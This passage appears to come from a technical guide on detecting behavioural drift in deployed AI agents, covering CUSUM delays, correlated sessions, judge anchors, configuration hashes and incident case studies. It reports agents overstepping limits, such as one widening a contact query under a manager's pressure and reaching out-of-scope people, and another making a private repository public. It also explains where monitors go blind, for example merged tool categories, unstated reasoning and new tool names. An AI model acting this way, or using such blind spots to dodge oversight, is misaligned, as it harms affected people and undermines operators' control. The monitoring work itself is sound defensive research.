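The inequality means that processing data cannot add evidence. Its left-hand side is the evidence that reaches the test, so it replaces I in the delay formula ln γ / I. The formula gives twice the delay if a measurement halves the evidence, and an infinite delay if it removes all of it.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated normally distributed data whose mean rises by half a standard deviation. Each observation provides 0.125 of evidence on average, which implies a detection delay of about 55 observations for an average run length of 1,000. If the instrument recorded only whether each value was above the old mean, much as an operator might store a judge's score as a pass or a fail, the evidence would fall to 0.075 and the delay would rise to about 92 observations.

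*Channel-aware Decentralized Detection via Level-triggered Sampling* (2012) expresses this kind of loss as the share of the evidence that survives, which is 60% here. An operator who knows what change to expect can reduce the loss by choosing a better cut-off. *Multi-Sensor Sequential Change Detection with Unknown Change Propagation Pattern* (2017) proposes the cut-off that maximises the divergence between the old and new readings. In this example, that cut-off would be about 0.4 standard deviations above the old mean and would preserve 64% of the evidence.

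The limit also applies to an operator who can log only part of an agent's activity. *FAST* (2026) proves that the shortest possible delay is then inversely proportional to the evidence in the most informative part the operator could log.

### A reversed order and a merged category

Suppose the email agent makes three calls in every session. It searches for a customer's record, asks a colleague to confirm the draft, and sends the email. After an edit to its prompt, it sends the email first and asks for confirmation afterwards. Each tool still accounts for a third of all calls, so a test on tool counts cannot detect the change. The counts of consecutive pairs are completely different:

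| Pair of calls | Times per session, before | Times per session, after |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then confirm | 1 | 0 |
| Confirm, then send | 1 | 0 |
| Search, then send | 0 | 1 |
| Send, then confirm | 0 | 1 |

A real agent would be less consistent. If it sent before confirming in 5% of sessions before the edit and 20% after, each session after the edit would provide an average of 0.14 nats of evidence. A CUSUM on the order of the calls would then need about 49 sessions to detect the change, with its threshold set for an average of 1,000 sessions between false alarms. If the policy required confirmation before sending, a temporal contract would catch the first session that violated it.

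Merging categories can also hide a change. Suppose 10% of calls send email, 20% send chat messages and 70% do other things, and the operator merges email and chat into "communication". If email rises to 20% and chat falls to 10%, communication stays at 30%, so a test on the merged categories can't detect the change. A test on the separate categories would detect it after about 100 calls. If email rises to 20% while chat stays at 20%, communication rises to 40%. Merging then hides only part of the change, and detection takes about 306 calls instead of 150.

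Finer categories can make a change harder to detect when the operator has to estimate the distributions from data. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because it compares tests for which both distributions are known. Suppose an operator compares 250 old calls with 250 new ones, using a 5% test for any difference. If email doubles from 10% to 20% of calls, a test with two categories, email and everything else, will detect the change about 88% of the time. A test that divides the other calls among 49 tools will detect it only about a quarter of the time, because chance differences among those tools obscure the change in email.

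### What each instrument can detect

The table compares six common instruments.

| Instrument | Changes it can detect | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool counts | Heavier or lighter use of a tool | Order, arguments and text |
| Sequences of calls | Reordering, loops and skipped checks | Anything inside a call |
| Arguments | Wider queries, weaker settings, new recipients | What the agent does with the results |
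| Text embeddings | Broad shifts in wording, topic or length | A wrong but plausible number |
| Stated reasoning | New justifications for the same actions | Reasons the model does not state |
| Judge scores | Changes in the qualities the judge scores | Qualities outside the scoring criteria |

Tool counts are easy to compute but need an up-to-date list of tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector that counts calls to the tools in its training data. If an agent uses only new tools, every count is zero. The paper also tests features that don't depend on tool names, such as the length of the trace and the share of calls that write data. These still work when a tool is new or has been renamed.

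An operator who records sequences has to decide how long they should be. *Taxi* (2026) sorted the steps of agents investigating flagged code into 29 behaviours. Knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3. Knowing the previous behaviour as well reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. Pairs therefore captured nearly all the short-range order, and there are only 841 possible pairs, compared with 24,389 possible triples. Pairs also distinguished the models. Claude and DeepSeek often consulted a tool for vulnerability patterns just before reaching a verdict, while the Gemini models rarely did, so pairs might reveal a provider's switch from one model to another.

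*EATS* (2026) reports a shift in pairs of consecutive tool calls. When its medical agent received evidence about how reliable its tools were in each case, the probability that it followed a question-answering tool with a classification tool, apparently to confirm the answer, fell from 0.29 to 0.16. The probability that it used the question-answering tool again rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and no other transition probability changed by as much as 0.05. Tool counts would probably have changed too, since the agent was replacing one tool with another, but they would not have shown that it was double-checking less often.

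Some changes appear only in the arguments that a model passes to its tools. In experiments by Dabas and colleagues, irrelevant memories altered these arguments. Each scenario fixed the tool in advance, so tool counts and sequences could not have changed. The researchers also scanned 6,062 real tools and found 608 with settings that looked susceptible. They provoked the effect in 42 of 50 flagged tools and in only 3 of 50 others. In one case, a model made a private repository public, which exposed code covered by health-privacy law.

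*DriftGuard* (2026) compares the agent's next action in paired continuations of the same task and records drift if the tool, the arguments or the structure of the calls differs. It scores the effects on security and task completion separately from drift, because a different action may affect neither.

### Widened queries and the people contacted

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (September 2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff and 415 contact records. The agent had to send quarterly updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In all 15 runs where a simulated manager complained three times that the agent had reached too few people, the agent widened a query by dropping at least one of these three conditions, but it contacted people out of scope in only two of those runs. When the manager complained six times, four runs had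 out-of-scope contacts according to the paper's table, but two according to its abstract.

The search tool required the agent to write its own filter, so the log recorded exactly which conditions the agent had dropped. Tool counts would not distinguish a widened search from an authorised one, because each counts as one search. Reading the text of the emails would not reveal the fault either, because the messages were all well formed with correct figures, and the fault was in who received them.

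The two measures would also give very different delays. Suppose widened queries and out-of-scope contacts each occurred in 1% of runs without pressure, and pressure then became routine. If each CUSUM were set to average 1,000 runs between false alarms, the one on queries would raise an alarm after two runs and the one on contacts after about 30. The quicker alarm may not indicate a violation, because the study counted a breach only when the agent sent a message and left open whether retrieving the extra records was itself unlawful.

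Simply counting ineligible recipients would have been misleading. Even without pressure, the agent contacted one to five ineligible people per run because duplicate records gave conflicting information about them. The researcher attributed these contacts to bad data rather than drift.

The simulated environment also had faults that could have changed the conclusion. In early trials, the search tool ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that misspelled one in a filter received unfiltered results. The database also listed the most compliant contacts first and returned only 50, so a broader query never reached the ineligible ones. This second fault caused no test to fail. The researcher found it by looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent, then discarded 51 pilot runs.

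### Embeddings of stated reasoning

An agent can keep taking the same actions for different reasons. For example, a credit agent might continue to approve 73% of applications but start relying on details that applicants can easily fake. *Recursive Governance* proposes monitoring the agent's written reasoning to detect such changes.

The monitor converts each passage of reasoning into a vector. It averages the vectors from a validation set to get a reference, averages those in a window of the 100 most recent passages in live use, and measures the angle between the two averages. For the highest-risk agents, it raises an alarm if the angle exceeds a threshold that chance alone would exceed in 5% of windows.

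The paper's most useful result is that estimating chance variation by splitting the 500 validation samples in half and comparing the halves sets the threshold too low. In simulation, this method flagged about 90% of the unchanged high-risk agents. The chance error in a comparison is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the two sample sizes, which is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the halves and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the real comparison. An unchanged agent's score is therefore normally 50% higher than in calibration. Because the vectors have 128 dimensions, the chance errors average out and the score stays close to its expected value, so it exceeds the threshold nearly every time.

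Repeatedly drawing samples of 500 and 100, the sizes used in the real comparison, solved the problem. All ten unchanged agents then stayed below their thresholds, and all seven altered agents exceeded theirs by a factor of at least 3.3. For the lowest-risk agents, which had only 50 validation samples, splitting the data had instead set the threshold more than twice as high as it should have been, which made real drift look mild.

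The simulation used artificial vectors and a large shift, so it tests the calibration but provides little evidence about real reasoning. The paper acknowledges that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The calibration also assumes independent samples, and its 5% limit applies only to a single window.

### A CUSUM within a single run

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses three CUSUMs to catch a failure before the agent's run ends. Each step produces three sets of numbers: an embedding of the output, measures of the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details of the action, such as the tool and any error. For each set, a small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step, and a CUSUM adds up the prediction errors. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest of the three totals crosses a threshold.

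Separate totals matter because only four of the 43 numbers the basic version records per step concern uncertainty, and a single average would dilute a shift confined to those four. Dubey sets the threshold from the highest total in each healthy run, so that about 5% of healthy runs trigger an alarm. This controls the probability of a false alarm in each run rather than the average run length.

Dubey deliberately introduced failures into real agent runs. The table shows how often the monitor detected them in different data sets.

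| Failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same steps | 48–100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five data sets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document from a search | 0–20% |

The monitor was weak on the last two because bad data often leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged. Dubey added measures of whether a tool's results matched the query and had the expected format. Across all content failures, detection rose from 27% to 58%. It did not improve in frameworks where the corruption left the logged text unchanged, as the information limit implies. Extra measurements can also be redundant. For example, removing the uncertainty measures made almost no difference.

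Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, detected only 55% of failures. It caught all 21 changes of goal but just 18% of the cases where a tool had returned corrupted content, all of which the monitor detected. The judge and the monitor missed different kinds of failure, which is a good reason to use both, although a judge can itself change over time.

The monitor needs to be calibrated on the model it watches. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and applied it to another, it did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model largely solved the problem. The monitor also needs time to accumulate evidence. On a benchmark built by other researchers, it detected fewer than 5% of failures, because 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first mistake. Almost every monitor tested missed slow changes of goal.

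An alarm from this monitor means that one run has probably gone wrong, which doesn't necessarily indicate lasting drift. To detect drift, an operator could record whether each run triggered an alarm and apply a second test to the proportion of runs that did.

### What counts as one observation

Calls in the same session tend to be similar because they share a customer, a task and a context. Twenty calls from one session therefore provide less information about the agent's overall behaviour than twenty calls from different sessions.

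The design effect measures this loss. If each session contains m calls and any two calls in a session have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall average is larger than for independent calls by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The factor follows from the variance of a session's total, which is the sum of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ times an individual variance. If the calls were independent, the total would contain only the m variances, so the factor is the ratio of the two sums, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 calls per session and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. A thousand calls then carry as much information about the average as about 208 independent calls (1,000/4.8).

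Ignoring the dependence between calls would cause many false alarms. If calls were independent, the earlier threshold of 120 emails a week would produce a false alarm about once a year. With a design effect of 4.8, the standard deviation of the weekly count rises from 9.5 to about 21, and the same threshold produces a false alarm roughly every six weeks.

Correlations this large occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 25 similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4.

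The standard correction, which comes from the social sciences, estimates uncertainty from differences between whole groups instead of individual answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied it to tests of language models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives the same formula for repeated scores from one judge, because five scores from one judge for the same answer are not independent.

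An operator has to match the correction for correlation to the comparison being made. If email makes up a different share of calls in research sessions than in customer-service sessions, calls within a session will look strongly correlated when the operator pools the two kinds. That correlation matters for a test on the overall share, but not for one that keeps a separate baseline for each kind of work. When an operator gives the same probes to two versions of an agent, the similarity between their answers to each probe makes the comparison more precise. *Who Gets Named* notes that the usual design effect would then correct in the wrong direction.

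### Copies of an agent that interact

Operators often run many copies of one agent, and treating each copy as a separate observation assumes that the copies are independent. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (November 2026), Zheng, Luo and Luu tested what happens when copies talk to one another. They put eight copies of a Qwen model in each group and gave them private briefs about how to divide a budget. Some groups discussed the budget for 30 rounds and others did not. All the copies answered a short personality questionnaire before and after.

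The questionnaire had nothing to do with budgets, yet the answers changed more in the groups that talked. The extra change, summed across five traits, was about 0.92 points in one scenario and 0.91 in the other, or roughly 0.18 points per trait. Much of it may come from producing a lot of text rather than from social contact. Copies that wrote privately for 30 rounds changed by about 0.7 points more than those that did nothing, and the difference between writing alone and talking was not statistically significant.

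Zheng and colleagues conclude that each group of interacting copies should count as one observation, which is the safe choice because nobody knows in advance how much the copies will influence one another. The measured loss of information was smaller than this rule assumes. Correlations within groups ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, and the largest implies a design effect of about 1.9, so eight copies would be worth about four independent ones. If an operator counts each copy separately, one odd conversation could spread through a group and look like eight separate signs of drift.

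### Sampling by session

The simplest way to handle correlated calls is to treat each session as one observation. The operator calculates one number per session, such as the share of calls that send email, and applies the sequential test to those numbers. The false-alarm guarantee then requires independence between sessions rather than between calls. However, the test can raise an alarm only at the end of a session.

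Xie likewise recommends treating the whole interaction as the unit of analysis and reducing it to a score suited to the task. The operator should also calibrate the threshold on whole sessions, because shuffling individual calls would break up the correlations within a session and make chance variation look smaller than it is.

If storage is limited, it is better to sample a few calls from many sessions than many calls from a few sessions. The table shows how many independent calls 1,000 stored calls are equivalent to when the correlation between calls in the same session is 0.2.

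| Sessions | Calls stored from each | Equivalent independent calls |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 208 |
| 200 | 5 | 556 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

A single call per session can't show the order of calls, so an operator who wants to detect whether an agent has started sending before confirming must store consecutive calls. An operator who already has 20 calls from each of 50 sessions should use all 1,000, since keeping one per session would leave only 50.

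Even sessions may not be independent. If the agent carries memories from one session to the next, or a delayed shipment prompts many customers to write on the same day, the operator may need to treat each day or week as a single observation.

### How much one conversation can reveal

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested five change detectors on 100-turn conversations in which models had to keep track of budgets, stock or schedules. The detectors were CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, EWMA, DDM and ADWIN. EWMA tracks an average that gives more weight to recent values, DDM detects a rise in the error rate, and ADWIN compares older and newer parts of a window whose length it adjusts.

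The main problem was what the detectors measured. As a conversation grew, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20, while a score for the similarity of repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 because the model kept giving similar wrong answers. A detector testing for a fall in this score could not have detected the loss of accuracy. A detector testing for any change might have raised an alarm, but the rise would have looked like an improvement.

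Even a direct measure of accuracy reveals little over one conversation. The paper calculates the smallest drop from 80% accuracy that a single check of the last 20 turns would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. It repeats the calculation for a monitor that divides the 5% among 67 checks.

| Conversations combined | Smallest drop, one check | Smallest drop, 67 checks |
|---|---|---|
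| 1 | 24 points | 38 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points |

These figures assume that turns are independent, and positive correlations would increase them. In simulations of the actual detectors, a single conversation was enough to detect only a drop of about 50 points, but the experiment's planned changes were between 10 and 30. Failing to detect those changes in one conversation is therefore weak evidence that they did not happen. The same calculation would help readers interpret other results, since Kaplan found that none of the earlier drift studies he reviewed stated the smallest change it could measure.

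The original version of ADWIN never raised an alarm because a software bug left out part of its formula. Correcting the bug did not change the conclusions, but an operator should check that a detector responds to a deliberate change before taking a lack of alarms as evidence that there is no drift.

### Many monitors at once

Monitoring several tools, arguments and scores for many agents multiplies the opportunities for false alarms. Suppose 100 agents each have a monitor with an average run length of 1,000 calls, and all make calls at the same pace. The 100 monitors together will give about one false alarm in the time each agent takes to make ten calls.

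To correct for this when each monitor is an e-detector, the operator can raise each threshold from 1,000 to 100,000. This guarantees an average of at least 1,000 calls per agent before any false alarm, and it adds only about ln 100/0.0444, or 104 calls, to the delay in detecting a doubling of email. The operator could instead average the 100 e-detectors and raise an alarm when the average reaches 1,000. This adds the same delay in the worst case, when only one agent has changed. If a new model changes many agents at once, the average reaches 1,000 sooner.

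A test on all the calls pooled into one stream would detect a shared change faster still. But if only one of the 100 agents doubled its use of email, email's share of the pooled calls would rise from 10% to just 10.1%.

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) describes three ways to measure errors across many streams. The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one reported change is false. The per-family error rate is the expected number of false reports, and the false discovery rate is the expected share of reports that are false. If an alarm automatically suspends an agent, the family-wise rate is a sensible choice because even one false alarm would wrongly suspend an agent. For a team that reviews a list of alarms every week, the false discovery rate is more useful because it tells them what share of the alarms they can expect to be false.

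Controlling the average run length does not control the false discovery rate. If no agent has changed, the first alarm must be false, so if the operator stops there, 100% of the discoveries are false, however long the alarm took to arrive.

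## Finding out what changed after an alarm

A drift alarm is evidence that a measured distribution has changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. The agent may be behaving differently, it may be getting different work, or the way its behaviour is measured may have changed. An operator who always blames the agent may roll back a good prompt because customers have started asking for more refunds.

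### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose the email agent handles refunds and general questions. It sends email in 30% of its calls on refunds and 5% of its calls on questions. Refunds make up 20% of all calls, so the overall email share is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. A faulty product then raises refunds to 60% of calls. The overall email share becomes 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%, although the agent handles each kind of task as before.

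The table compares this with a real change in conduct, per 1,000 calls.

| | Emails on refunds | Emails on questions | All emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original behaviour | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| More refund requests | 180 of 600 (30%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Changed conduct on refunds | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 200 (20%) |

Unlike a test on the overall share, a separate test for each type of task can distinguish the last two rows, because the email rate on refunds stays at 30% in one and rises to 80% in the other.

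If both the mix of tasks and the agent's conduct have changed, the operator can divide the rise between them. For each type of task, the operator multiplies the change in its share of calls by its average email rate, and the change in its email rate by its average share of calls. Each average is of the values before and after the change. Added up across all types of task, the first product gives the part of the rise due to the mix, and the second gives the part due to conduct. For example, if refunds rise to 40% of calls and the email rate on refunds rises to 42.5%, the overall share again reaches 20%. The mix accounts for 6.25 points of the increase and conduct for 3.75.

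The two effects can also cancel out. If refunds fall to 10% of calls while the email rate on refunds rises to 55%, the overall share stays at 10%, and a test on that share will miss the change in conduct.

Separate tests can also detect a local change much sooner. Suppose the agent has ten equally common types of task, all with a 10% email rate, and the rate doubles in one of them. The overall rate rises only to 11%. With an average run length of 1,000, the formula ln γ / I gives a detection delay of about 12,800 calls for that rise. A test on the affected type needs about 156 calls of that type, or about 1,560 calls in all.

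With e-detectors, the operator can run ten tests without raising the thresholds. Each call starts a new gambler in only one of the ten detectors, so the gamblers still put in one unit per call in total. The average run length therefore stays at least 1,000 calls however the mix of types changes, as long as conduct within each type stays the same.

In a simulation, Li found that pooling topics hid a decline that affected only the helpfulness of creative writing. A cheap model scored every reply, and a stronger judge scored 30% of them. When the decline was mild, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while a monitor with a separate e-process for each topic and scoring criterion detected it in about 73% of runs. When it was severe, the pooled monitor detected it in 42% of runs and the other in 95%.

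Tests within a task type can mislead if the type mixes different kinds of task. For example, if "refunds" combines late deliveries with damaged goods, a change in the balance between them could look like a change in the agent's conduct. Finer types reduce this problem but leave less data for each test. The operator should label tasks by what the customer asked for, because labels that depend on what the agent did will change when its conduct changes.

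### Weighted conformal martingales

Sorting tasks by type is practical when there are a few obvious types. For inputs that vary in many ways, *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor designed to adapt to harmless changes in the inputs and raise an alarm for other changes.

A model that predicts patients' risk of sepsis illustrates the problem. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the model should still work, because its training data included many of them and their risk is easier to predict. If the patients become much older than those in the training data, the predictions may fail. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children could also make the predictions fail, even if the patients' ages stay the same.

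The monitor adapts by reweighting its old data. In the email example, refunds have become three times as common (60% of calls instead of 20%), so each old refund call gets a weight of 3. Questions have become half as common, so each old question call gets a weight of 0.5. The old record contains 60 emails on refunds and 40 on questions, which now count as 60 × 3 + 40 × 0.5 = 200 per 1,000 calls. The reweighted baseline is therefore an email share of 20%, which is consistent with the new share.

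WATCH applies these weights to individual observations. It measures how far each outcome is from a model's prediction, then calculates the weighted share of baseline errors that are larger. This share is a p-value. If only the mix of inputs has changed and the weights are correct, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler then multiplies their wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

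where ε is −1, 0 or 1. If ε is −1 and the error is larger than 90% of the baseline errors, p is 0.1 and the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4. When the p-values are uniform, the average factor is 1, so Ville's inequality again limits the probability of a false alarm. Mathematicians call the wealth from a series of fair bets a martingale, and methods that rank new observations among old ones "conformal", hence the name weighted conformal martingale.

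A second monitor tests only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts to adjust its weights. Prinster and colleagues use the two results together to diagnose the cause:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | A mild change in inputs, to which the monitor has adapted |
| Change | Alarm | A change in inputs too extreme for the monitor to adapt to |
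| No change | Alarm | Different outcomes for the same inputs |

For the email agent, the input would be the customer's request and the outcome would be whether the agent sends an email. The last diagnosis would then mean that the agent's conduct had changed. But the table has no row for a change in both inputs and conduct. If the agent began sending emails for a larger share of refund requests just as those requests became more common, the rule would attribute the change to the inputs.

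The false-alarm guarantee also holds only if observations are independent, the outcomes for any given input follow the same distribution as before, and the weights are exactly right. In practice a classifier estimates the weights from recent data, so a poor estimate could cause an alarm even if conduct hasn't changed. The method can't reweight a kind of request that never appeared in the baseline.

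The paper assumes bag sufficiency, which means that a new observation can depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this assumption after a review with Claude Opus 5 showed that earlier versions had left it out. Independent observations always satisfy it, but an agent's steps often don't, which is another reason to treat each session as one observation.

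Prinster and colleagues ran their experiments on tabular data and images, and left agents to future work. On medical spending data, an unweighted monitor raised alarms after a harmless change in the inputs, and the weighted one did not. In another test, they brightened a growing share of images. The weighted monitor raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes, but did when the brightening was severe and affected 70% of the images.

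In the medical data, the weighted monitor took an average of 116 observations to detect a real change in the outcomes, compared with 537 for an earlier test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. Both had a 1% limit on the lifetime probability of a false alarm. When both were instead set to an average run length of 20,000, their delays were similar, at 102 and 111 observations.

### Telling a changed agent from a changed judge

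A fall in a judge's scores may mean that the agent's messages have become worse or that the judge has become stricter. Li separates these explanations with the anchor set, a group of human-scored items that the judge regularly rescores. The agent didn't produce these items, so a change in the agent can't affect their scores. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones shifts, the judge must have changed.

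The main e-process monitors the judge's scores for new outputs, and a second one monitors the gap on the anchors. When both raise an alarm, it is hard to tell whether the agent has also changed, because a stricter judge alone would lower the scores for new outputs.

Under Li's rule, when the main process raises an alarm, the operator waits for a set number of further positions in the stream, called the guard window. If the anchors have raised an alarm by the end of the window, the verdict is "judge". Otherwise it is "system", Li's term for the product the judge is scoring. With a window of 300 and a main alarm at position 700, for example, the operator would wait until position 1,000 before blaming the system.

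If only the system has changed, the probability of a "judge" verdict is at most 10%, however long the window. The opposite mistake has no such limit. If the judge has changed, the verdict depends on whether the anchors raise an alarm soon enough, which depends on how many anchors there are and how often the judge rescores them.

The table shows verdicts for assistant replies, with 60 runs per row and a window of 50. The change in the judge was an artificial drop of 0.25 in its scores.

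| What changed | 200 anchors, one rescored every 5 positions | 50 anchors, one rescored every 20 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 none, 2 judge | 60 none |
| System | 41 system, 17 none, 2 judge | 40 system, 20 none |
| Judge | 60 judge | 48 system, 12 judge |
| Both | 60 judge | 50 system, 10 judge |

With too few anchors, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of the 60 runs where only the judge had changed. The larger anchor set typically detected the change after 120 positions, but the smaller set took 420, and by then the main process had usually raised its alarm and the window had closed. Results for summaries were similar. When the judge had changed, the verdict was "judge" in 114 of 120 runs with enough anchors and in 8 of 120 with too few.

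Li also tested a real update, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors, the verdict was "judge" in all 60 runs on replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries, with "none" in the other ten. Two of the alarms on replies probably came before the update, which would explain why Li's comparison of detectors gives a detection rate of 97%. With 50 anchors, the method detected the update in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The method never attributed the change to the system, but this is weak evidence for the rule because the new judge was more lenient and the main process raises an alarm only when scores fall. The update was therefore unlikely to make the system look worse.

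A stricter scoring prompt was a better test because it lowered most scores. On replies, the verdict was "judge" in 91 of 120 runs with a window of 50, 102 with a window of 150, and 110 with a window of 300. In the other runs, the verdict was that the system had changed. On summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores further, a window of 300 gave the right verdict in all 120 runs. Li reports this as 240 of 240 in the text, but the results table contains only 120 runs.

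Half of those runs also contained a real decline in the system. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict for them, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. So a real decline went unreported in 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on replies. After a "judge" verdict, the operator should restore the old judge or recalibrate the new one, then rescore recent outputs to check whether the agent has declined too.

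The method may also miss a judge that has changed only on one topic, such as coding, because it pools the anchors across topics. If people's standards change, the old human scores may no longer be a valid reference, and the anchors will need new human scores.

### Hashes and change logs

If the instrument and the mix of tasks are unchanged, the next thing to check is the agent's configuration. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes software that calculates a short code, called a hash, from 18 settings, including the system prompt, tools, model and access level. Editing even one character of the prompt changes the hash. The software keeps a dated history of the settings, and when the hash changes, it lists the differences for the operator to review.

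Unlike a statistical test, a hash detects an edit at once and needs no baseline of behaviour. It is especially useful for what Quadri calls definition drift, where someone edits an agent after approval without triggering a new review. But an agent can change while its hash stays the same, because, as Quadri notes, the method can't detect changes in the tools' environment, in the documents the agent searches, or in the model a provider serves under the same name.

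A change log can cover some of these gaps. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions*, the security specialist Pierguido Iezzi recommends fixing the model version and keeping a dated log of every approved change, including vendor releases, fine-tuning and prompt updates. If a monitor detects drift that the log doesn't explain, a person should investigate. Iezzi says that he and his colleagues have not tested this approach against a live adversary.

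The call after CUSUM's last reset to zero before the alarm is an estimate of when the change began, so the operator can concentrate on log entries from shortly before that reset. In the email example, an alarm typically comes about 140 calls after the change, or roughly a day later if the agent makes 1,000 calls a week.

A matching date is still weak evidence of the cause if the team changes things often. A team that makes an average of two changes a week at random times has an 86% chance of making at least one in any given seven-day period, so most false alarms would have a plausible explanation in the log. Undoing the suspected change and measuring again gives much stronger evidence.

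### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's account of its infrastructure bugs in 2025 shows how hard diagnosis can be even for a provider with access to all its own records. Users began to report worse responses from Claude in early August. Anthropic eventually found three bugs:

| Bug | Start | First fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | Worse responses from Sonnet 4 |
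| A server setting was wrong | August 25 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| A compiler fault affected the choice of tokens | August 25–26 | September 4 | The most likely token sometimes disappeared |

The routing bug affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share of requests affected peaked at 16% two days later. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to such a routine change.

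The fault also caused some users repeated problems and others none, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too. Here again, pooled data can hide a local change. Comparing quality between groups of servers might have exposed the fault sooner, but an outside customer usually can't tell which server handled a request.

The compiler fault was older than the August 2025 update that triggered it. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem, and the workaround also masked this deeper fault. Anthropic removed the workaround in August because it believed that it had fixed the cause, and the removal exposed the fault.

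None of these bugs would have changed a customer's configuration hash. Customers could check the provider's public incident log, but the log can lag far behind. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of this incident, announced that the company had identified the causes on September 12, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

### A shift with a disputed cause

In spring 2026, a Claude Code user found a large behavioural shift in logs of 234,760 tool calls. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reports that Claude read an average of 6.6 files per edit up to February 12, but 2.0 from March 8 to 23. Claude produced the analysis from the user's logs, and InfoQ attributes it to Stella Laurenzo.

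The analysis links the shift to shorter reasoning and to a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that this setting affected only the display. He pointed instead to two other changes. Claude Opus 4.6 began setting its own reasoning length on February 9, and the team lowered the default effort on March 3.

Judging by the dates, the February change is a more likely explanation than the hidden reasoning. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, but Claude's reasoning didn't start to disappear from the logs until March 5. According to the analysis, the reasoning was also an estimated two-thirds or so shorter by late February.

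The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. This increase can't explain the fall in February, but it may have contributed to later falls. Because the published ratios pool several projects, we can't tell from them whether Claude was reading less on the same kind of task or doing more tasks that needed little reading.

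Anthropic had stronger evidence for another cause of that spring's complaints. On April 16, it added an instruction limiting Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final response. Weeks of testing beforehand had found no problem. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

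### An order of checks

After an alarm, an operator should determine separately what changed and whether the agent broke any rule. The rule check should come first because a violation may need an immediate response, whatever caused it.

1. Check all traces since the estimated start of the change against the policy. Have a person read a sample for breaches that code can't detect, such as a rude tone.
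2. Measure the behaviour again on new data, since the alarm may be false. If the email share is still 10%, it will usually be between about 7% and 13% in the next 500 independent calls.
3. Check the instrument. Look for changes in logging or tool categories, and use anchors to test any judge.
4. Compare behaviour within each type of task to separate a new mix of work from new conduct.
5. Compare configuration hashes, the change log and the provider's notices with the estimated start date.
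6. Undo the suspected changes one at a time in a test environment, and run fixed probes with and without each one.

If none of these checks identifies a cause, the operator should record the cause as unknown. An unexplained change may come from an unannounced model update or someone tampering with the agent's data, so it deserves more attention than an explained one.

The two verdicts can occur in any combination, as these versions of the email example show:

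| Situation | What changed | Rule broken? |
|---|---|---|
| More refund requests, no limit on email | Mix of tasks | No |
| More refund requests, limit of 150 emails a week | Mix of tasks | Yes |
| An edited prompt leads to more email, all of it authorised | Agent's conduct | No |
| The agent emails an unauthorised address, and nobody can find out why | Unknown | Yes |

In the second case, the agent treats every request as before but still exceeds its limit, so the operator may decide to raise the limit instead of changing the agent. In the Claude Code logs, the agent drifted by reading fewer files per edit and violated the user's written conventions by abbreviating variable names.

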